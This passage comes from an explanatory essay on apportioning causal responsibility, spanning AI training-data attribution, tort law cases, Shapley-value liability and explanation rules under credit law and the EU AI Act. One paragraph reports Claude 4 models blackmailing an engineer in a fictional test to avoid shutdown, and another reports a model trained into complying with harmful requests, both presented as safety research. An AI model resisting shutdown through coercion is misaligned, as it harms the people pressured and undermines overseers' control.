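Planted causes are unusually concentrated. A behaviour that arises by accident may come from thousands of examples. Nautiyal cites a study by Blank and colleagues in which the source of sycophancy was spread so widely that filtering it out meant losing much of the data. But some laboratories have traced accidental behaviours to particular training data.

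Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) concerns OLMo 2 7B, an open model that began to comply with some harmful requests during a late stage of training, but only when the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. This stage used 378,000 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as better. The researchers recorded how the model's internal signals differed between the new, compliant answers and the old refusals, then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between their better and worse responses matched. In many of the highest-ranked pairs, the response marked as better complied with a harmful request and the other refused.

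They then retrained the model after changing the data:

- Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs cut harmful responses by 63%.
- Swapping the "better" and "worse" labels on highly ranked pairs cut them by 78%.
- Removing all the data generated by four of the 20 models that had supplied it cut them by 84%.

This is strong evidence because the prediction could have failed. But the percentages are not shares of responsibility. The data removed in the first and third experiments can overlap, so the 63% and 84% can't be added together, and swapping labels both removes training to comply and adds training to refuse. A stricter control would also help. Goodfire compared removing pairs chosen by its ranking with removing random pairs from the whole set. *From Behavior to Provenance* compares removing the highest-ranked tasks of one kind with removing random tasks of the same kind, which tests whether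 the ranking adds information beyond the kind of task.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the reward used to train that personality was higher for answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than for other answers to the same problem.

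Anyone with the data could check the 66.7% figure, because each mention belongs to a single response and there is no joint part to divide. But the figure does not measure the share of mentions that the reward caused. The habit grew during training at nearly the same relative rate in answers without the Nerdy prompt, so the reward probably caused some of the other mentions. Mentions fell when OpenAI retired the personality, then rose again with GPT-5.5, which never offered it. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It has since removed the reward and filtered the data for later training, but its account gives no results from a model trained that way, so the evidence is weaker than Goodfire's.

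Adding data can also test an explanation. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: that Anthropic's behavioural training had rewarded this behaviour, that it had spread from other training, or that safety training had a gap and the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text. They favour the third. In one experiment, training on documents about the model's intended character and on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

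A gap in the training data cannot be removed to test its effect, so filling it is a sensible test. If the new data had made no difference, the third explanation would have been much less plausible. The improvement does not rule out the other two, since good examples might also counteract a bad lesson learned elsewhere. The researchers' better evidence against those two is that the models' behaviour improved during later reinforcement learning, when a misdirected reward should have made it worse. Retraining a model without the suspected data would have tested those explanations more directly, but the researchers did not do this.

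### Reporting a set instead of a score

If the facts allow several answers, an attribution method could report all of them. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) suggested this in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, after proving that a single attribution sometimes cannot provide both *recourse* and *robustness*. An attribution provides recourse if it points to a change that would get the person a better decision. They define robustness as continuity, which means that a small change in the input should not change the explanation abruptly.

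Their running example is a website that rejects profile photos in which the person does not stand out from the background. Suppose the website accepts a photo if the two differ in brightness by at least 7 units, and the user can darken or lighten the person by up to 8. If the person is 4 units darker than the background, only darkening works, because lightening by 8 would leave them just 4 units lighter. If the person is 4 units lighter, only lightening works. A continuous score that is negative for "darken" and positive for "lighten" must therefore be zero for some photo between these two. A score of zero means "no change", although the user could still get that photo accepted by changing it. Giving a set of options instead of a score avoids the problem, because the set can contain "darken" for the first photo, "lighten" for the second, and both for photos in the middle.

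Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) had already applied similar thinking to rankings in *Partial Order in Chaos*. They proposed ranking one feature above another only if it scores higher in every sufficiently accurate model, and otherwise leaving the two unranked. In a small demonstration, they trained five neural networks on artificial data in which the first two of four features played identical roles. The second feature had a higher average score than the first, 4.65 to 3.90, but the second most accurate network reversed the order. Their method leaves these two features unranked but still places both above the third and fourth. Comparing two features within each model can also settle more rankings than comparing their ranges of scores across models, because the ranges may overlap even when the order is the same in every model.

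Readers need to know whether an interval reflects incomplete data or the choice of splitting rule. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) calculates a lower and an upper limit for each feature's SHAP score when some of the data is incomplete and could fall into the model's categories in different ways. Its most cautious version assumes the worst case for each limit, which widens the interval. More data could narrow this interval, but not the range of 1 to 2 for *x*₁ in the two-input function, which comes from the choice of splitting rule.

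An interval that covers only the *least core* can exclude the Shapley value, which is the score that most software calculates. The least core is the set of divisions that come as close as possible to satisfying every group when the core is empty. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the Shapley value gives a group of players more than any division in the least core does. This can happen when the group adds much less once the other players have joined.

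### Are intervals too wide or too costly?

An interval may be too wide to use. A manager setting the procurement department's bonus needs one number, not a range from 44 to 82.5. A wide interval does at least show the manager that most of that number would come from the rule and not from the department's results, and it may still be enough to determine a ranking.

The more practical problem is the amount of computation required. Finding the exact range can require the output for every group of players, and a sample of groups may miss the extremes and make the range look too narrow. Covering all good models is harder still. Laberge and colleagues note that calculating the full set of good models is intractable except for linear models with a standard measure of error, although they found ways to work with a few other types of model.

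An alternative that takes little computation works if each player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. A player's share then lies between what it produces alone and what would be lost without it. For 18 form fields, a bank could find every field's limits with 38 runs of the model: one with all the fields, one with none, 18 with a single field and 18 with one field missing. For the three towns, these limits match the ranges exactly. If each player adds less to larger groups, what it produces alone becomes the upper limit and what would be lost without it becomes the lower.

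The shortcut fails when contributions rise and then fall. Each of the three connections that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 matters only if it joins second. Measuring what each adds when it joins first and last would therefore give a narrow interval near zero, although the true range is about 0 to 68 percentage points. Measuring all eight combinations of the three connections would reveal this, but each added connection doubles the number of combinations.

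## How do philosophers and courts apportion responsibility among joint causes?

Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether joint causes have shares of responsibility at all, and courts have had to decide what to do when nobody can determine those shares. A judge who orders one of several polluters to pay for a clean-up has to set an amount, whereas a researcher can report a range of possible shares.

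### Bricks and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that an effect can't be divided into shares among causes that interact. When two bricklayers build a wall together, the number of bricks that each one laid is a fair measure of their contributions. But when one worker only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the amounts of mortar and brick would be an absurd way to divide the credit. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes and how many from his environment.

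He distinguished this from the problem of telling alternative causes apart. A doctor may be able to find out whether a patient's disorder comes from one rare gene or from many genes with small effects. That question has an answer even if there is no answer to how much the genes contributed.

Geneticists had tried to avoid the difficulty by dividing the variation in a population instead of one individual's height. Suppose one variety of a plant grows to 20 cm at any temperature, while another grows to 20 cm in the cold and 40 cm in the warmth. In a cold region, all the plants are the same height. In a warm region, the difference between the varieties accounts for all the variation. If both varieties and both temperatures are equally common, the standard calculation assigns a third of the variance to variety, a third to temperature and a third to their interaction. Each variety responds to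 temperature in the same way in all three cases, so the percentages depend partly on how common each variety and temperature is.

They are also a poor guide to the effect of a change. Keeping every plant warm removes the variation in temperature, but it raises the variance in height from 75 to 100, because half the plants are now tall instead of a quarter. Lewontin recommended instead studying the *norm of reaction*, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. It is much like a value function and contains everything a grower needs to predict what a change would do.

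The philosopher Elliott Sober developed the argument in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988). He separated how much each cause contributed from what difference each one made. For example, a 40 cm plant would have reached only 20 cm if it had been the other variety or had grown in the cold. Variety and temperature each made a difference of 20 cm, and a gardener could check both figures. But these differences are not shares of the plant's height, because the two factors together added only 20 cm.

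### Can something be more of a cause?

People often speak as though causation comes in degrees, and some philosophers think it does. Alexander Kaiserman's *Cause and Context* (2016) aims to bring philosophical theories of causation closer to the way scientists and lawyers reason about causes. He has also argued that people who wrongfully help to cause a loss should be liable only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to it.

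Suppose a bridge that can carry 10 tonnes collapses when a 9-tonne lorry and a 2-tonne car cross it together. It seems natural to say the lorry contributed more. A theory that implied otherwise would have trouble explaining why most people would hold the lorry's owner responsible first.

Critics in tort theory, the study of the law on wrongful injury, can reply that the bridge would have stood if either vehicle had been absent. Each vehicle was necessary for the whole collapse, so neither caused only part of it. On this view, a percentage can express how badly each driver behaved, but not how much of the collapse each one caused.

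Both sides have a point. The lorry contributed more of the weight, and because weights add up, nine-elevenths is a correct share of the load. But the collapse depended equally on both vehicles, so treating that figure as the lorry's share of the collapse needs a further argument. "More" may refer to several different comparisons. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld examines what it can mean to call one cause of a harm more important than another, and looks for a way to apportion legal responsibility by combining two of these meanings.

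### How close was each cause to being decisive?

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), proposed a measure that doesn't require dividing anything. A factor's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome is

1/(1 + *k*),

where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would make the factor decisive. If it is not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

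If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six supporters is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each one's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. This fits the intuition that people bear less responsibility for a result that was never in doubt. It also explains how a voter can be a cause of an 11–0 victory even though changing that vote alone would not have changed the result.

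These degrees add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 election, so they are not shares of responsibility for a single outcome, which would add up to 1. The measure is more useful for finding how much redundancy a system has. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check whether a machine is fault-tolerant, since no single component of such a machine should have a high degree of responsibility for its working.

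The degree of responsibility depends on which changes the analyst allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers an election in which one person controls 1,000 votes, another controls one, and both support the winner. If the first person could have split the votes 500–500, the single vote would have been decisive after one change, so the second person's degree of responsibility is 1/2. If the 1,000 votes must stay together, no change could make the single vote decisive, and the second person's degree of responsibility is 0.

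Chockler and Halpern give an example with a similar problem. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits it first. Billy never misses, so his rock would have broken the bottle if she had not thrown. Suzy's degree of responsibility depends on whether the analyst is willing to imagine Billy throwing and missing, even though the facts about the throws are the same either way. It is 1 if the analyst allows this possibility, and 1/2 if the analyst rules it out because Billy never misses, since her throw is then decisive only if Billy doesn't throw.

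Epidemiologists use another measure whose values need not add up to 100%. The *attributable fraction* of a disease is the share of cases that would not have occurred without a given exposure. Suppose 50 people in a group of smokers who breathe factory dust develop a lung disease. If only 5 would have developed it without smoking, 90% of the cases are attributable to smoking. If only 10 would have developed it without the dust, 80% are attributable to dust. The total is 170% because many cases needed both exposures.

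In phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder of metabolism, a genetic defect and an amino acid found in ordinary food cause damage together. The damage is 100% attributable to the gene and 100% attributable to the diet. Both figures are useful, and from the second, doctors know that they can prevent the damage by changing what a child eats. A health authority would go wrong only if it treated such figures as shares of a total and concluded, for example, that controlling smoking and dust together could prevent 170% of lung disease.

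### Divisible and indivisible harm

In American tort law, courts dealing with joint causes first ask whether the harm is divisible. If two people's dogs each kill some of a farmer's sheep, and witnesses saw which dog killed which sheep, each owner pays for the sheep their own dog killed. If two careless drivers collide and break a passenger's spine, there may be no sensible way to say which part of the injury each driver caused.

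The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, says that courts should apportion a harm by cause if there is "a reasonable basis" for working out each cause's contribution. If not, each wrongdoer is liable for all of it. Under this rule, known as *joint and several liability*, the injured passenger can collect the full amount from either driver. A driver who pays may be able to recover some of the money from the other, and a court can then divide the bill according to fault or fairness.

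The Restatement explains that when a harm is indivisible, "courts have refused to make an arbitrary apportionment for its own sake". Thomas wanted accountants to refuse for much the same reason. A court's refusal still affects who pays. If one driver is bankrupt, the other may have to pay everything. If the court had limited each driver to half, the passenger would have lost the bankrupt driver's half.

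### The railroads' 9%

In *Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether pollution at a site in Arvin, California, was divisible. The company Brown & Bryant had distributed farm chemicals there since 1960, at first on 3.8 acres of its own land. In 1975 it expanded onto 0.9 acres owned by two railroads. Chemicals leaked into the soil and groundwater, the company became insolvent, and by 1998 the state and federal governments had spent more than $8 million on the clean-up.

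Federal law made the railroads liable as owners of part of the site. The trial court calculated their share from three figures:

- Their land made up 19% of the site.
- The company had leased it for 45% of the time that it operated there.
- Two of the three main chemicals accounted for the pollution from the railroads' land that needed cleaning up, and those two caused about two-thirds of such pollution at the whole site.

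The court multiplied 0.19 by 0.45 by 0.66 to get 5.6%, which it rounded up to 6%. It then increased this by half, to 9%, to allow for errors.

The appeals court found this evidence too weak and held the railroads liable for the entire cost. The Supreme Court restored the 9% share. It conceded that the two-thirds figure had less support than the others, but said any mistake was harmless because the margin for error cancelled it out. Without the two-thirds figure and the margin for error, the share is 19% of 45%, or 8.6%, which also rounds to 9%. The trial court had also found that spills on the railroads' land contributed at most 10% of the contamination.

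The 9% was an estimate of something measurable, unlike a share of a wall built with bricks and mortar. Litres of a spilled chemical add up, so a complete record of the leaks could have proved the court wrong by showing that the railroads' land was the source of 3% of the pollution, or 20%. The court said that the division has to rest on evidence and that considerations of fairness have no role at this stage.

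The estimate was still rough. *The Burlington Court's Flawed Arithmetic* (Mugdan, 2010) is entirely about the equation. Multiplying 19% by 45% counts the railroads' land as part of the site even in the years before the company leased it. If we instead count 3.8 acres for the company's 28 years of operation and 0.9 acres for 13 years, the railroads' land accounts for 9.9% of the total use. The difference is small, but both calculations assume that each acre leaked at the same rate, and there is little evidence for that. Most of the spills came from loading and mixing chemicals, which the company mainly did on its own land.

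A more serious problem is that the court divided the pollution but ordered the railroads to pay a share of the clean-up cost. The federal government pointed out that nobody had found what the clean-up would have cost if the railroads' land had been the only source. If any leak into the groundwater required the same $5 million pumping system, however large the leak, the railroads' pollution might have cost $5 million to clean up by itself, yet added nothing to the cost of cleaning up the rest. The volume of their pollution could not then determine their share of the system's cost.

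Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented partly because the trial judge had worked out the formula for apportioning the costs without help from either side, each of which had argued for all or nothing. She would have sent the case back so that both sides could challenge the formula.

### One offender among thousands

The U.S. Supreme Court faced a harder case in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). A woman known as Amy had suffered sexual abuse as a child, and thousands of people had obtained images of the abuse. Her lost income and treatment costs came to nearly $3.4 million. Doyle Paroline pleaded guilty to possessing child sexual abuse images, including two of her, and a federal statute required him to compensate her for the losses that resulted from his offence.

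Nobody could show that Amy would have lost any less if Paroline had never seen the images. She didn't know who he was, and thousands of others would still have had them. Under the ordinary legal test, a defendant causes a harm only if it would not have happened without him, so Paroline had caused none of Amy's losses. But every other possessor could make the same argument, although together they had plainly caused great harm.

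The justices gave three answers:

- Justice Anthony Kennedy, for the majority, held that Paroline should pay an amount that reflected his "relative role in the causal process".
- Chief Justice John Roberts, joined by two others, thought that the statute as written allowed no award.
- Justice Sonia Sotomayor thought that Paroline should be liable for the full amount, with a payment schedule to prevent unfairness.

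Kennedy acknowledged that existing tests for causes of this kind are "a kind of legal fiction", but thought the law needs them to avoid turning victims away because too many people have harmed them. In a well-known example from a later Restatement, three people lean on a car and push it off a cliff. Any two could have done it, so the car would have fallen even if one of them had not leaned on it, yet the law treats all three as causes.

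Kennedy told judges to set the amount by considering factors such as the number of offenders, how many images the defendant had, and whether he had passed them on. He refused to give a formula, but said the award should not be severe for someone in Paroline's position, nor a token sum.

Roberts replied that a court could only "pick an arbitrary number", and that "arbitrary is not good enough for the criminal law". He cited earlier cases in which trial courts had awarded Amy less than her full losses. Their awards ranged from $50 to $530,000, on facts he considered essentially alike. He added that an honest estimate of Paroline's relative role would have to count everyone who had seen the images. Amy's lawyers had put Paroline's share at 1/71,000, or $47, the kind of trivial award that the majority ruled out.

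The majority probably could not answer the $47 objection by looking more closely at causes. Kennedy wanted the award to make offenders recognise that they had harmed a real person, and this purpose, more than any fact about Paroline's causal role, explains why $47 would be too little.

Even so, Roberts called the majority's approach sensible as a way to design a compensation system. But he thought Congress had instead asked for the amount of loss that resulted from this defendant's offence, and that no such figure was available. Kennedy also accepted that no one could identify a separate loss that Paroline had caused. They disagreed mainly about whether a court may adopt a reasonable convention when a statute seems to require a fact.

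Sotomayor treated Amy's injury as indivisible, so she did not need to calculate each offender's share. She wrote that someone has to bear the risk that other offenders never pay, and she thought Congress had placed that risk on the offenders, not the victim. Her solution is the easiest to reconcile with the causal facts, but it could have made one man liable for what thousands of others had done, and federal law gave him no clear way to recover money from them.

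Congress settled the matter with the *Amy, Vicky, and Andy Child Pornography Victim Assistance Act of 2018*, which adopted the majority's "relative role" test but added a minimum of $3,000 per defendant. A victim cannot recover more than her total losses. Amy's were $3.4 million, which 1,134 defendants paying the minimum would cover. The $3,000 is a convention known in advance, not a measure of what any offender caused, and it prevents the very small awards that worried both sides.

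### Dividing liability with the Shapley value

Some economists think cooperative game theory could give courts a more systematic method. In *How to share joint liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) treat the wrongdoers as players and define the value of each group as its *potential damage*, the monetary damage the group would have caused without the others.

Suppose a careless driver injures a cyclist, and a surgeon then worsens the injury by operating badly. The driver alone would have caused $40,000 of damage. The surgeon alone would have caused none, since the cyclist would not have needed an operation. Together they cause $100,000. The Shapley value assigns $70,000 to the driver and $30,000 to the surgeon, because it splits the extra $60,000 equally between them.

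A judge may think the surgeon behaved much worse. The *weighted* Shapley value can reflect this by splitting the joint part unequally. If the surgeon's misconduct counts three times as much as the driver's, the surgeon pays $45,000 of the $60,000, and the driver pays the other $15,000 plus the original $40,000. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, argue that this matches the two steps in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which apportions damage first by causation and then by responsibility.

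Dehez and Ferey use the core to define which judgments are acceptable. In this example, the surgeon could object to paying more than $60,000, since the driver would have caused $40,000 of damage anyway. The driver can't object to paying at least $40,000. Every division within these limits corresponds to some weighting of the two people's misconduct. A judge who charges the driver $80,000 has assigned them two-thirds of the joint damage, and can be asked to explain why they deserve twice the surgeon's weight. The method's main advantage for a court may be that it separates the part of a judgment that rests on causal evidence from the part that rests on a view about fault.

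Dehez and Ferey also say that the Shapley axioms agree with basic principles of tort law. *Relative Responsibility for Cartel Damages* makes a similar argument about companies that illegally fixed prices together. The victims should receive full compensation (completeness), two firms whose membership in the cartel had identical effects should pay the same (symmetry), and the result should not depend on whether a court handles several damages together or separately (additivity).

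The method doesn't solve the problems in the two court cases. In *Burlington Northern*, nobody knew what the clean-up would have cost for each source of pollution alone, so the court lacked the value function that the method requires. In *Paroline*, applying the symmetry condition to 71,000 interchangeable offenders would assign each of them the same $47 that the majority considered too little.

The core also fails when each wrong was enough by itself to cause the harm. If two people separately start fires and either fire would have burned down a house, each can object to paying anything because the house would have burned anyway. No division of the damages meets both objections, but a court would hardly excuse both of them. Under the Shapley value, each pays half. That is reasonable, but the justification has to be the symmetry between them rather than the difference either fire made.

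### From causing to blame

A person can cause a harm without being to blame for it. Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. They imagine ten marksmen who shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because each believed there was a one-in-ten chance of firing the fatal shot.

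Chockler and Halpern also discuss a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor did not know of this danger, the degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the doctor *should* have known, because the danger was well documented, and should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high if it is calculated from what a competent doctor would have known. The causal facts are the same in both cases, so the court has to decide which state of knowledge to use. They add that their definition leaves out intentions and the alternatives open to the person, both of which matter to moral blame.

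Negligence law applies such standards. The injured person normally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard that duty required, and thereby caused the harm. The driver of the 9-tonne lorry may have added most of the weight on the bridge but done nothing wrong, if a sign gave the limit as 15 tonnes. The blame might then belong to whoever put up the sign, even though they added no weight.

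Legal liability does not always require blame either. The railroads in *Burlington Northern* had to pay because they owned part of the polluted land, even though their tenant, Brown & Bryant, had spilled the chemicals. The statute imposed strict liability, which does not depend on fault. Shell had sold Brown & Bryant two of the pesticides and knew that one of them often spilled during deliveries. The trial court put Shell's share of the clean-up cost at 6%, but Shell paid nothing. The majority held that knowledge of the spills was not enough, because the statute covered a seller like Shell only if it had "arranged for" the disposal of waste, and Shell had not intended the spills. It had given distributors safety manuals and discounts for improving their equipment.

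Ginsburg dissented because Shell controlled the deliveries. Shell had switched from drums to bulk tanks to save money, and had specified the equipment for transferring the chemical, although spills occurred at every delivery. She and the majority accepted the same findings about what had leaked, so a more accurate figure than 6% would not have helped them agree on whether Shell should pay.

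## What can an attribution prove in an audit or a dispute over blame?

Courts can make someone pay for harm without knowing exactly how much of it that person caused. Laws that require companies to explain automated decisions do not require exact shares either. If a model refuses someone a loan, for example, the lender does not have to calculate that debt accounted for 58% of the refusal. Companies must give reasons or a general description, and they can mostly choose the method themselves. This makes the laws easier to follow, but it also lets a company choose a method that hides what it does not want to disclose.

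### What do the rules require?

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to specific reasons for the refusal. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the purpose of this requirement from the 1976 legislative history. Applicants should learn, for example, that they changed jobs too recently or already owe too much, rather than only that they did not meet the lender's standards.

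According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on these notices, a lender must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal. These must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must include a principal reason even if its link with creditworthiness is unclear, as it might be for the age of the applicant's car. But it need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary sets no number of reasons, but says more than four are unlikely to help.

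It also accepts various ways of choosing the reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for applicants who only just passed or for all applicants. The lender can also use any other method that gives results substantially similar to either of these. Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and requires 100 to pass, and an applicant gets 85.

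| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against those who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 23 | 15 | 3 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 25 | 27 | 10 | 12 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 13 | 18 | 3 | 8 |
| Payment history | 40 | 42 | 34 | 2 | −6 |

A lender that gives two reasons would cite income and debt under one method, and debt and length of residence under the other. Both notices are acceptable. Because the points simply add up, the factors have no joint effect to divide, and each shortfall equals the size of the factor's Shapley value with that comparison group as the baseline. If the factors interacted, the lender would also need a rule for dividing their joint effect, which the commentary does not supply. The rules still exclude some answers, since neither method would put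 payment history among the top two reasons.

The EU's AI Act has two relevant provisions. The first requires the provider of a high-risk system to prepare a technical file for the authorities. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists the contents, including the system's general logic, "the relevance of the different parameters", and the technical measures that help users interpret the system's outputs. The phrase about parameters comes closest to requiring an attribution, but it appears in a list of design choices, next to what the system is designed to optimise for, and it doesn't specify a number or a method.

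The second provision, in the European Commission's *Article 86* text, gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the organisation that used the system. These must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

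An amending regulation of July 2026, available in the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, left the wording of both provisions unchanged, although it lets smaller companies file simplified technical documentation. It also postponed the duty to prepare that documentation because standards and guidance were late, according to the Council of the EU (2026). AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, as the industry association Leaseurope notes, and the rules for such systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 still applies from August 2026 because it is in a different chapter, which the amendment did not postpone. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed, so it is unclear how much a refused applicant can demand before December 2027.

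### Would two analysts file the same explanation?

If the law accepts more than one method, it matters how much the methods' answers differ. Different circuits can pass the usual tests for the same behaviour, so Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested whether two competent analysts using the same model and software, but different defensible settings, would put the same statement in an Annex IV file.

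The model was GPT-2 Small, and the behaviour was completing a sentence with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices, using only options from published implementations:

- the search method
- what replaces a removed signal
- how to corrupt the sentences
- how to score a circuit
- how strict the cut-off for the circuit's size is
- the wording of the prompts
- which random sample of prompts to use

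The full plan had 18,480 combinations. One of the seven search methods crashed every time, which left 15,840. Mahale published the plan and the thresholds before the main run, so that nobody could choose them to suit the results. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into one of nine short statements of whether it lay mainly in the model's early, middle or late layers, and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

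Two randomly chosen combinations produced different statements 73.2% of the time, compared with a maximum of about 89% for nine statements. The most common statement, that the circuit was distributed and mainly in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the combinations. The next most common, that it was sparse and mainly in the late layers, came from 28.5%. An authority that received both would have two contradictory accounts of the same behaviour.

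| What the analysts have in common | Pairs of statements that differ |
|---|---|
| Model, task and software | 73.2% |
| The same, plus the way of scoring circuits | 59.4% |
| Model, task and software; statement leaves out size | 57.3% |
| The same, plus the circuit's size | 27.1% |
| For comparison, random circuits of equal size; statement leaves out size | 38.2% |

Agreeing on how to score circuits lowered the 73.2% figure the most, while agreeing on any other single choice lowered it by at most about three percentage points. A standards body could easily standardise the wrong choice if it judged by circuit size. The replacement signal and the corrupted sentences together explained nearly 79% of the variation in size, while the scoring method explained under 1%, even though it had the largest effect on the statements.

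Circuit size explains much of the disagreement. The 2,067 largest circuits all led to the most common statement, so the contradiction between early and late layers is mostly between large and small circuits. But when Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, more than a quarter of the pairs still led to conflicting statements about the layers. That is above the 20% limit set beforehand but below the 38.2% for random circuits of equal size, so the searches do find something real about the model.

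The circuits might be interchangeable, as those in the copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly were, but Mahale argues that they are not. Two circuits were typically both right or both wrong on 60% of the sentences, almost exactly what chance would produce given their accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it looks because accuracy rose from 51% to 95% with circuit size. The least accurate circuits barely perform the task, so their agreement reveals little about mechanisms. The most accurate ones agreed on 92% of the sentences. That was no more than expected by chance, but it shows only that they made their few errors on different sentences.

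Mahale also proposes a test of whether such evidence is fit to file. The company lists the settings that a competent analyst could defend, with a published source for each, and publishes the program that turns circuits into statements. It then calculates π\*, the fraction of settings that give the commonest statement. The evidence passes if

π\* ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the disagreement that the authority will tolerate. The company would also report how many settings produced nothing. With a tolerance of 20%, π\* must be at least 80%, and here it was 41.1%. Mahale tried coarser statements too. The simplest, meant for a person affected by a decision, had only two possible versions and reached 72.9%.

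The study covers one small model and one task, and the results could differ for larger models. In 52.3% of the combinations, no circuit met the size cut-off. The cut-off excluded 0.3% of the combinations that used one scoring method and 77.9% of those that used another, so a single method supplied 52% of the surviving circuits instead of the planned 25%. Mahale plans to repeat the study on a second model, Pythia-160m. Annex IV also does not require companies to say which layers contain a circuit, so a company could fail this test and still describe its system's general logic in another way.

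The test is useful because an authority can apply it without deciding which analysis is correct, but its result depends on who lists the settings. Suppose six of ten settings support statement A and four support B, so π\* is 60%. If the company adds 30 published variants of a method that always gives A, π\* rises to 36 out of 40, or 90%, and the evidence passes with a tolerance of 10%. Requiring a source for each setting would not prevent this, since every variant has one.

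### What if the company under audit chooses the method?

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative uses of explanations from adversarial ones. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative method. A bank that has refused a loan has an incentive to give an explanation that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the decision. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanation methods leave so many choices open that the bank can pick a convenient explanation without anyone noticing.

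Pliatsika, in *We need to explain our explanations*, gives an example with made-up auditions for a television show. Men with a muscle score between 50 and 100 go on a waiting list, but women in that range also need a height score above 50. A woman who scores 91 for muscle and 47 for height is rejected, and her agent wants to know why she did not make the waiting list. With the usual SHAP settings, which compare her with all contestants, muscle is the most important feature, although sex also scores high. When Pliatsika compared her with the people on the waiting list and explained only that outcome, muscle contributed nothing and sex was the main reason.

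Both sets of attributions are correct Shapley values. An organiser accused of discrimination would prefer the first, and could defend it as the software's default. But the auditor doesn't need to dispute the settings. Under the show's rules, a man with the same scores goes on the waiting list, and the auditor can check that the model follows those rules by changing only the contestant's sex.

A company can also influence the scores before anyone calculates them. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes an audit in which a vendor prepares the data and trains the model, and the auditor sees only SHAP scores. For example, the vendor can record race in four categories or as one category against the rest, and this choice changes how important race appears. Vendors have to make such choices anyway, so it would be hard to prove that one of them meant to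 deceive.

A company could also exploit random variation in training. Caraker and colleagues point out that the main reason in a refusal notice could change with the random seed, although their theorem about overall importance doesn't establish how often. If the reasons do change, a lender could train 20 equally accurate models and deploy the one with the least embarrassing reasons, and each notice would still truthfully describe the model that made the decision.

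Bordt and colleagues doubt that auditors can solve the problem by testing the explanations. They write that an auditor can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the decision. An auditor with enough access to do more can usually test the decisions directly, which makes the explanation redundant. They conclude that allowing a company to use a black-box model, one whose workings nobody can readily follow, also gives the company some discretion. A regulator unwilling to grant that discretion should require a model simple enough to inspect.

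This is a strong argument against accepting a company's scores as proof, but an auditor can still use them to decide what to test. In another of Pliatsika's examples, the model wrongly rejected some contestants who belonged on the waiting list. Their SHAP scores suggested that it was underestimating the effect of height. Pliatsika then changed only their height and found that the model's threshold was about 50.3 instead of 50. This result would be just as convincing if Pliatsika had chosen to test height on a guess.

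### Can someone else fix the method in advance?

Accounting standards are a precedent. A company must follow depreciation rules written by others, and it can't choose among them after seeing its profits. A regulator could set similar rules for attributions by specifying, before a lender trains its model, the comparison group, how to fill in missing fields, which fields to treat as one, and how to split joint effects. The score would still depend on convention, but every lender would calculate it the same way, and an auditor could repeat the calculation.

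The amended AI Act requires the Commission to ask Europe's standards organisations, without undue delay, for further standards that help companies comply with the Act and product laws together. Such a standard could name one attribution method, although nothing in the provisions on explanation would require it to.

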